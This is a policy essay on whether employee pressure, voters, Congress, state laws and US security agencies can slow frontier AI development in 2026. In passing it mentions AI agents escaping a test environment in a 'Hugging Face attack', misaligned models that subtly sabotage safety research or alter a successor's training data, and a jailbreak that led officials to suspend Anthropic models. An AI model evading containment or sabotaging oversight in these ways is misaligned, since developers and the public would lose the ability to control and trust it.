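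Early in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. They wanted their own companies to refuse as well. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, but it added clearer limits on domestic surveillance after criticism from staff and the public, so the protest may have changed the terms of its military work.

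### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier developers (later 1,171) signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies and countries may need to "buy time" as AI takes over AI research, and that they currently lack both the technology and the institutions to do so together. The employees aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

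Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. This makes the letter poor evidence that staff can make reluctant leaders change course.

The letter may still have made leaders more willing to slow down together. Schulman wrote that he signed partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A rival seems more likely to slow down too if its chief scientist has signed. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown less than seven weeks later, but his essay gave other reasons, and he might have written it without the letter.

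AI leaders asked the government for a slowdown in September. President Trump then dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of pretraining work, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wanted companies to agree on a pace for AI development, perhaps with a temporary ban on some capability advances, and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

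Jacob Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. But he worried that a company under enough pressure would eventually have to skip steps in overseeing its models. He left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his shares vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to promote the company.

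Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views. Within a week, senators were discussing a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) linked the growing alarm to his resignation. But Coxon admitted that leaving wouldn't slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. His resignation influenced politicians far more than losing one researcher could have affected Anthropic's progress.

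### Why companies listen, and when they might stop

Companies listen to their researchers mainly because researchers are hard to replace. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers threaten to quit unless it delays a training run. If people do all the research, the company could lose about a tenth of its research output, or more if the 100 are unusually good. If AI does 90% of the research, the same 100 people account for only about 1% of the output, and the company's leaders might let them go.

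However, employees' leverage could rise before it falls. If AI does nine tenths of the work, the remaining tenth can delay everything else, and the people who can do it become extremely valuable. If only 20 people at a company could tell whether a training run had gone wrong, those 20 could stop its research by refusing to work. Staff who want binding commitments from their employer should probably ask for them before AI can do these remaining tasks too.

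The company would also know how much it depended on these 20 people, so it could pay them enormous sums or choose people who already agree with its plans. One commenter on Shlegeris's post suggests that automation might let a company run a secret project with a tiny trusted group while everyone else works on ordinary products. The other employees could still resign, but they wouldn't know about the project and so couldn't object to it.

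Automation would also take away many chances for employees to refuse. Today, an executive who wants to switch off a safety monitor before a big training run needs an engineer to do it, and the engineer can say no or tell colleagues. If a model can make the change, the executive doesn't have to ask a person.

### Whether automation gives small teams more reach

Automation could also help a small safety team, because its members could direct AI researchers. If a company ran the equivalent of 100,000 AI researchers, a ten-person team with 3% of the computing power would have 3,000 of them, and even 0.3% would provide 300.

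But in the first case, the rest of the company would have 97,000. The team could do far more work without narrowing the gap with the people making the models more capable. That would be fine if aligning AI took a fixed amount of work, since the team would finish it sooner. But if each new generation of models creates new problems, the team might have to solve them faster and faster to keep up.

AI may also be worse at safety research than at making models more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #194* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. That may not hold for later models, but developers can measure a model's speed or problem-solving much more easily than its trustworthiness. If AI improves most at work that is easy to score, safety research could fall behind even if the safety team keeps its share of the computing power.

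Ten people would also struggle to check the work of 3,000 researchers. If the models were misaligned, they could produce safety research that looked convincing but was subtly wrong. A small team therefore gains the most from AI when its members can check a result much faster than they could produce it. For example, a model might find an input that makes another model lie, and a person could confirm the lie in a minute.

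### Whether to stay or leave

Shlegeris usually advises safety researchers against leaving a company that has very few of them, though he says it depends on their skills. A company with ten people working on misalignment loses a tenth of them when one leaves, while a company with 200 loses 0.5%. He therefore thinks his argument applies much less to Anthropic, where many people would try to implement reasonable safety measures anyway.

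In his experience, most people who left over a lack of caution did so less to protest than because they found the company unpleasant to work at and thought they could do better research elsewhere. Another commenter disagreed about how quietly they had left, recalling around six people who publicly criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk on their way out.

People who leave have also seen how much they could achieve inside, so their departure is some evidence that they couldn't achieve much. The evidence is weak, because someone can do useful work and still find the job unbearable. People who stay risk gradually adopting the company's view of itself, and those who stayed to have influence might no longer want to change anything after a few years. Kokotajlo warned that what counts as reasonable inside a company depends on the majority's opinions and on everyone's incentives, so companies naturally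 conclude that it would be good for humanity if they won the race.

Shlegeris's argument also gives capability researchers little reason to stay. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon resigns, the lab loses someone who makes its models more powerful, rather than a safety researcher who checks them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thinks researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Even if they are right, that is a much weaker reason to stay than being one of ten people trying to prevent a disaster.

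Employees can sometimes speak out without resigning. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Few employees in other industries could publicly say this about their employer. His statement attracted attention partly because Coxon had just resigned, so people who leave may make it easier for those who stay to be frank.

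### What the law protects

An employee can lawfully resign and say that AI is dangerous in general. Telling an official about one particular model is riskier, because the company might treat the details as confidential and fire or sue the employee. In the United States, legal protection depends on what the employee reports and sometimes on the employee's job:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
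|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | Illegality, waste, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public |
| Federal laws for private companies | Employees in areas such as finance | Particular kinds of wrongdoing, which rarely include AI risks |
| Most state laws | Employees | Violations of the law |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees who assess or manage serious safety risks | Breaches of SB 53, or dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage |
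| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers |

Unlike most states, New York also protects some warnings about dangers that aren't illegal. In California, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late changes to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects. An engineer who discovered a danger by accident while working on something else might not qualify.

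Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to show what federal law lacks. If an OpenAI employee had realized beforehand that the agents could get out and had told a government agency, it is unclear whether any current law would have protected them, because letting a test environment become unsafe isn't necessarily illegal. The federal bill would cover a warning like this as long as the employee reasonably believed it. It would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear about them.

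Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

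The defense bill was also stuck. In July, the Senate failed to get enough votes to begin debating it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members were still trying to add provisions on chip exports at the start of December. If the protections don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

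Even under a good law, staff would have to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. A court might take a year or more to decide a case like this, and a rapid transition could be over by then.

A law could still help if it gave people the confidence to report a danger in the first week, and if the official who received the report had the power to act on it. Such a law would do little for someone like Coxon, who objected to the direction of a whole industry and had no specific violation to report.

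### How to find out what staff can change

Companies could settle much of the argument about how much influence alignment teams have by publishing how often those teams asked for a delay, for how long, and what leaders decided. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, but outsiders don't know whether its safety staff had to push for that decision. Embedded evaluators could collect these records at several companies. If leaders usually accepted delays of a few days but refused delays of a month, alignment teams would have much less influence than their companies' public statements suggest.

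An experiment could test whether AI helps small teams find more flaws in models. Researchers could plant the same flaws in several models, some obvious and some deliberately concealed, and ask teams of ten to find them, giving some teams thousands of AI assistants and others almost none. They would need to repeat the test as models improved and count false alarms as well as discoveries. If the teams with more assistants found more of the obvious flaws but no more of the concealed ones, the extra assistants wouldn't make up for having so few people.

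Employees' leverage is harder to test without an actual dispute. Suppose a tenth of the researchers left a highly automated company over a safety decision in 2027. If progress barely slowed and the company's leaders kept to their decision, other employees would learn that threatening to leave no longer worked. If the leaders gave in, it would matter a great deal whether they needed those researchers' skills or only feared the publicity.

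## Whether public pressure becomes binding rules

In polls since at least 2023, most Americans have said they want AI development to slow down. By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law to slow it. For opinion to become law, enough voters have to care about AI when they choose candidates, both chambers have to agree on a text, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto. The law also has to cover the models that matter, including those that companies use only internally.

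### What Americans say they want

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

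A majority already wanted to slow AI development in July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reports that 72% preferred to slow development and 8% to speed it up. The two polls asked different questions, so the drop from 72% to 64% doesn't show that people have become less concerned. Congress paid far more attention to AI safety in 2026 than in 2023, but the change can't be due to a new majority for slowing down, since that majority already existed.

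Voters agree much less about what to do. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS on September 16–18, 2026, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the US had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). A senator could cite public opinion to support mandatory audits and to oppose a halt.

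### How much AI mattered in the midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, their largest House majority in an election since 1990, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Campaigners often cite the combined figure of 56%.

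The 56% figure is easy to overread because the question combined AI with data centers and a voter can consider several issues major. It is compatible with evidence that other issues mattered more. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, put the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ahead of data centers among voters' concerns. In CBS's own exit poll, data centers were similarly a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin guessed that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans.

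An August survey of 1,000 adults offers some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). But a survey like this can't show which came first. Some people may have turned against data centers because candidates they already liked were criticizing the facilities.

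Politicians may act on the result anyway. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). A Republican who believes that colleagues lost their seats because of AI has a reason to support some regulation, even if the economy was the main cause.

### Votes on data centers

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states and chose new limits or requirements in 40. The most common type caps a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Others limit a building's size, give residents a say over large projects, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, according to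 The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

The industry's spending didn't prevent these losses. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that tech companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group has an interest in a dramatic figure, but the campaigns' 40 wins out of 41 would be impressive even if the ratio were 10 to 1.

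These measures restrict buildings but don't regulate how a company tests its models. A developer could obey all of them and still use a misaligned model to build its successor in an existing data center. It could also build its next data center in another state. If enough places adopted limits, computing power might grow more slowly nationwide, but that would take years. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm from data centers, while only 13% mentioned broad distrust of AI and the industry.

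The local campaigns also had an easier task. Residents could vote directly on something they could see from the road, and most of the measures needed only a majority. The United States has no national referendum, so people who want federal rules on model safety have to go through Congress.

### The votes a federal law needs

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, two thirds of the members voting in each chamber can override the veto. The table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat, including the independents who caucus with them, votes yes.

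| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats from January 2027 | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Passing the House | 218 of 435 | At least 259 | None |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |

Three House races were still undecided in late November, so the last figure could fall to 28. An override would need votes from a quarter of the 44 Senate Republicans but only about 18% of House Republicans, which makes the Senate the harder chamber. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one.

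Winning the support of four Republican senators seems feasible. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have their own AI safety bills, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Winning eleven will be much harder for anything the president opposes. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that Trump promised before the election to "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later said he might work with Democrats on healthcare.

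Measures to limit what AI costs households can win large cross-party majorities. In November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. That margin would be enough to override a veto, but the bill doesn't regulate models.

### Why Congress didn't act before the election

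Public alarm peaked in September, after Coxon's resignation, but Congress did not act before the election. In the Senate, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a safety bill, but the talks stalled and they ruled out committee action before November (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that his chamber wouldn't act on AI before its six-week recess (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). No bill reached the president, so his veto power hardly mattered at this stage.

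In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI, which are mostly remembered for the technology executives who attended. Several bipartisan bills failed to become law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy contributed to this failure because the public couldn't follow the proposals or see why they were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away.

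In January, Johnson will lose the power to keep a bill off the House floor, and Democrats will set the schedule in both chambers. Senate Democrats have reelected Schumer as leader, and his office promises comprehensive AI legislation. Democrats will still have to agree on a text that at least four Republicans can accept.

### The main bills in December 2026

The bill that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would create a federal program to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, combines its emergency power with regular oversight. The Sanders–Casar bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

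| Bill | What developers would have to do | What the government could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Give a program in the Energy Department the information it needs to test their most advanced systems | Release by a company that doesn't take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day | The sponsors asked for a vote in September, but the bill hasn't become law |
| FRONTIER Act | Report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing safety | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan is rewriting it |
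| Sanders–Casar | Submit plans before development and get approval before public release | All advanced development until the new department has written safety rules, and superintelligence permanently | Sanders plans to revive it in January |

Of the bills that might pass, the FRONTIER Act is best suited to a rapid transition because it explicitly covers internal use. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would also require companies to disclose how much they use AI to build new models and to have auditors check. It would override state AI laws only if they were less strict. These changes would make the law more useful, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to them, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If she does, she would lose a Republican who could help persuade others.

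The Sanders–Casar bill is the furthest from becoming law. Under it, companies that broke the law could be split up, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even some safety campaigners won't support it. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The bill may still help the FRONTIER Act by making it look moderate.

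Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran are sponsoring a narrower proposal that would have companies keep a working "kill switch" for their AI systems, and Kennedy promised a similar bill in the Senate. Under Lieu's plan, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches, incident reporting and whistleblower protections could win supermajorities. A kill switch would help with an AI that is visibly attacking a power grid, but not with one that quietly alters its successor's training data.

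In mid-September, senators said none of the three AI safety bills before them was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). In early December, the Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas would reach a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Any of these bills not passed by January 3 will expire with this Congress.

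### Ways around a veto

Congress has to pass some bills every year, including those that fund the government and the annual defense bill. If members add an AI provision to one of them, the president can't veto the provision without vetoing the whole bill. Suppose the defense bill required AI companies to report any case of a model escaping its test environment. Trump might dislike that requirement, but to block it he would also have to veto the bill's other provisions, such as a military pay rise.

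In December 2020, Trump vetoed the defense bill, partly because it didn't repeal legal protections for social media companies. Congress overrode him within ten days, the only override of his first term. Republicans who wouldn't defy him over a separate AI bill might do so to pass a defense bill that included AI rules.

However, negotiators from both parties decide what goes into these bills, so controversial measures usually drop out. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed adding chip export limits to this year's defense bill. Those limits might slow China, but they don't require American developers to do anything about misalignment. Wiblin's first choice for such a deal is money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. That would give the government more experts but no power for them over companies.

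Hearings don't need the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, and Wiblin wants them to ask which models each company is training and whether it has hidden embarrassing safety tests. Executives would have to answer under oath. A committee could learn about an internal model this way months before the public, but couldn't order the company to stop using it. A company could also fight a subpoena in court for longer than a rapid transition might last.

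Congress might still waste time deciding who should investigate. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, while incoming chairs of existing committees have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response. It has no power to compel anyone, but it could help members understand what happened sooner.

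### What the industry's money achieved

The two largest AI spending networks in the midterms disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favors light federal regulation. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won. Public First, backed partly by Anthropic, favors stricter rules. It spent over $63 million, and its candidates won 10 of 17 races, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

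These win rates don't show which network had more influence, because a group can improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto industry's main group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats.

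*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But most of that money came from crypto. The AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections by late October, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The November results are therefore weak evidence of whether AI money can win a close race.

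Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The network spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Since the side that spent less won, the money may not have decided the race. The network's spending could still have frightened other legislators, which Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, said was its purpose. The network's win rate would not count any bills those legislators quietly dropped as a result.

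The November elections probably reduced that fear. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost a seat that should have been safe, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, also won House seats.

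Donations can also help people get access to lawmakers between elections. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, members and senior staff took part three to four times as often. Such access may let a company's lobbyist explain what is wrong with a bill to the person drafting it, though it doesn't guarantee a vote.

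### What campaigns added

Campaigners have had more success collecting signatures than getting rules adopted. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and no leading developer announced a pause. The institute also organized the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

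Two other groups have lobbied politicians, especially in Britain. By December 2025, ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 members of the UK Parliament to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. PauseAI, which organizes protests, got 60 British lawmakers to sign a letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise. Signing a letter is easy for a politician, though, and doesn't commit them to vote for a particular law.

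In December 2026, Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement. It wants to halt all frontier AI development so that Congress has time to write good laws. The campaign started too late to affect what happened in 2026, but it will be a useful test of whether a mass campaign changes votes in 2027.

An experiment in Michigan suggests that calls from constituents can change how legislators vote. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get calls about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. If the same effect applied to the 44 Republican senators, it would produce about five extra votes, enough to end debate but not to override a veto. The real effect would probably be smaller, because senators already hear a great deal about AI and some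 would have to defy a president of their own party.

Several new bipartisan efforts appeared within about a week of Coxon's resignation, which fits Wiblin's view that the resignation and the Hugging Face attack mattered most. But Hawley, Blumenthal, Obernolte and Trahan had all introduced their bills before the attack. Campaigners and policy groups had also spent years explaining why a misaligned AI might carry out such an attack, which may have helped politicians take the news seriously. A reasonable guess is that the incidents made Congress pay attention, while earlier advocacy affected which solutions it considered. Nobody knows how much of the support would exist without the campaigns.

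### What the state laws show

California, New York and Illinois have all passed binding rules on frontier developers, so public concern can become law even when the industry is rich and the president is hostile. But the first two laws became much weaker on the way to enactment.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and allowed the state to sue when they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener then wrote the milder SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed.

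New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Tech companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the text much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Lobbying may not explain every change, since a governor may want states to have similar rules, but Hochul and California's governor both moved in the direction the companies wanted. Illinois moved in the opposite direction by adding independent audits.

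OpenAI now wants Congress to build on all three laws. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposes published safety plans, yearly audits, whistleblower protections and mandatory testing by CAISI before the most capable models are released. It also says decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

But CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The proposed duty to report serious incidents covers deployed models, so it might not apply to one that sabotages research inside the company. Certified outside assessors would look at internal use, but only periodically. OpenAI would accept a good deal of inspection here without letting the government stop it. (It proposed shared limits on AI capability in November, which could go further.)

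Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. One national rulebook is simpler for companies than 50, but people who want stricter rules could end up worse off, because a weak federal law would prevent California from passing a stronger one. Whether federal law should override state law is also a main dispute between the groups that spent money on the midterms.

States may offer the fastest route to binding rules for the next two years. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Trump can't veto state laws, although in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Wiblin wants California to take big steps immediately, as a stopgap until Congress can act. A California law that let officials suspend internal use of a dangerous model would apply to several leading developers because they are based there. None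 of the three existing state laws gives officials that power.

### What would settle it

The best evidence on whether public pressure will become binding rules would be a recorded vote in 2027 on a bill that lets officials stop a company from using a model internally. With support from four Republican senators, Congress could pass the bill and Trump would have to decide whether to veto it. With 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives, Congress could override a veto. A lopsided vote for a kill switch or more CAISI funding would be much weaker evidence, since members can support those without slowing any company down.

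Pollsters could help by asking about trade-offs. A voter who says AI is moving too fast might still reject a candidate who wanted to slow it down if that meant a weaker stock market or a smaller lead over China. If support for AI safety held up when polls mentioned such trade-offs, politicians would have more reason to believe that voters would reward them for passing a law that involved them.

Irreplaceable could measure its own effect by randomly choosing half of the districts whose representatives are undecided and campaigning only there. If after six months many more representatives had sponsored a safety bill in those districts than in the other half, that would be good evidence that campaigning works. To measure the industry's influence, researchers could compare each state bill's first draft with the version the governor signed, and check which deletions companies had asked for. If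 bills repeatedly lost the power to stop a model after companies objected to it, that would be strong evidence that public pressure produces binding rules only where developers will tolerate them.

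## What US security bodies have done, and how likely more is

While Congress was debating AI bills in 2026, the executive branch twice used existing laws against a frontier developer, both times Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon excluded the company from military work after it refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with its models. In June, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for almost three weeks.

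### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

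Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

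The next day, officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model. They had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

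Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. It now needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m.

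### What Anthropic objected to

Anthropic obeyed within five hours but disputed the reason for the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could block every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

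The company didn't dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence, and said this order had neither.

David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents both accounts and calls the facts "murky". He adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order, which made it look more like a punishment. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected, according to Fortune (2026).

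### How the ban ended

Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei mostly stayed out of the negotiations, which reduced friction. His co-founder Tom Brown led for Anthropic, and the company flew two of its security experts to Washington. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined by phone from a summit in France, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). CAISI also took part.

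On June 26 Lutnick let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to help them run tests, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports a test of how much capability the jailbreak had added. In Amazon's most serious example, Fable 5 had written code that exploited a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

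The government had meanwhile influenced OpenAI's release of its new GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. OpenAI, which had just seen another company face consequences for refusing the government, said on June 26 that it would first offer the model only to government-approved partners, as the administration had requested.

### Why officials could move so quickly

Fable 5 went offline less than two days after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. No legislature could act that fast, and it shows that the US government can intervene during a rapid transition if it wants to. But officials were making a simple request. They wanted Anthropic to take a product offline, which didn't require them to understand how the company had trained it.

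Officials also needed a tip from Amazon, whose researchers could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. If Anthropic had used the model only for its own research, no customer would have found the jailbreak, and Jassy could not have mentioned it. The June order is therefore weak evidence that officials would act quickly on a dangerous internal model.

Lifting the order took much longer than issuing it. The restrictions lasted 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month transition. If officials shut down the wrong model in a real emergency, they might spend weeks negotiating over it while a more dangerous one kept running at another company.

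### How well they understood the problem

The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, so officials weren't relying only on Amazon. US government testers had also helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who criticized the order for having no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger behind it.

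If Anthropic's results are right, comparing Fable 5 with weaker models would have shown that the jailbreak gave hackers little they didn't already have. Officials either didn't make that comparison before the order or weren't persuaded by it. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the risk, but it says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

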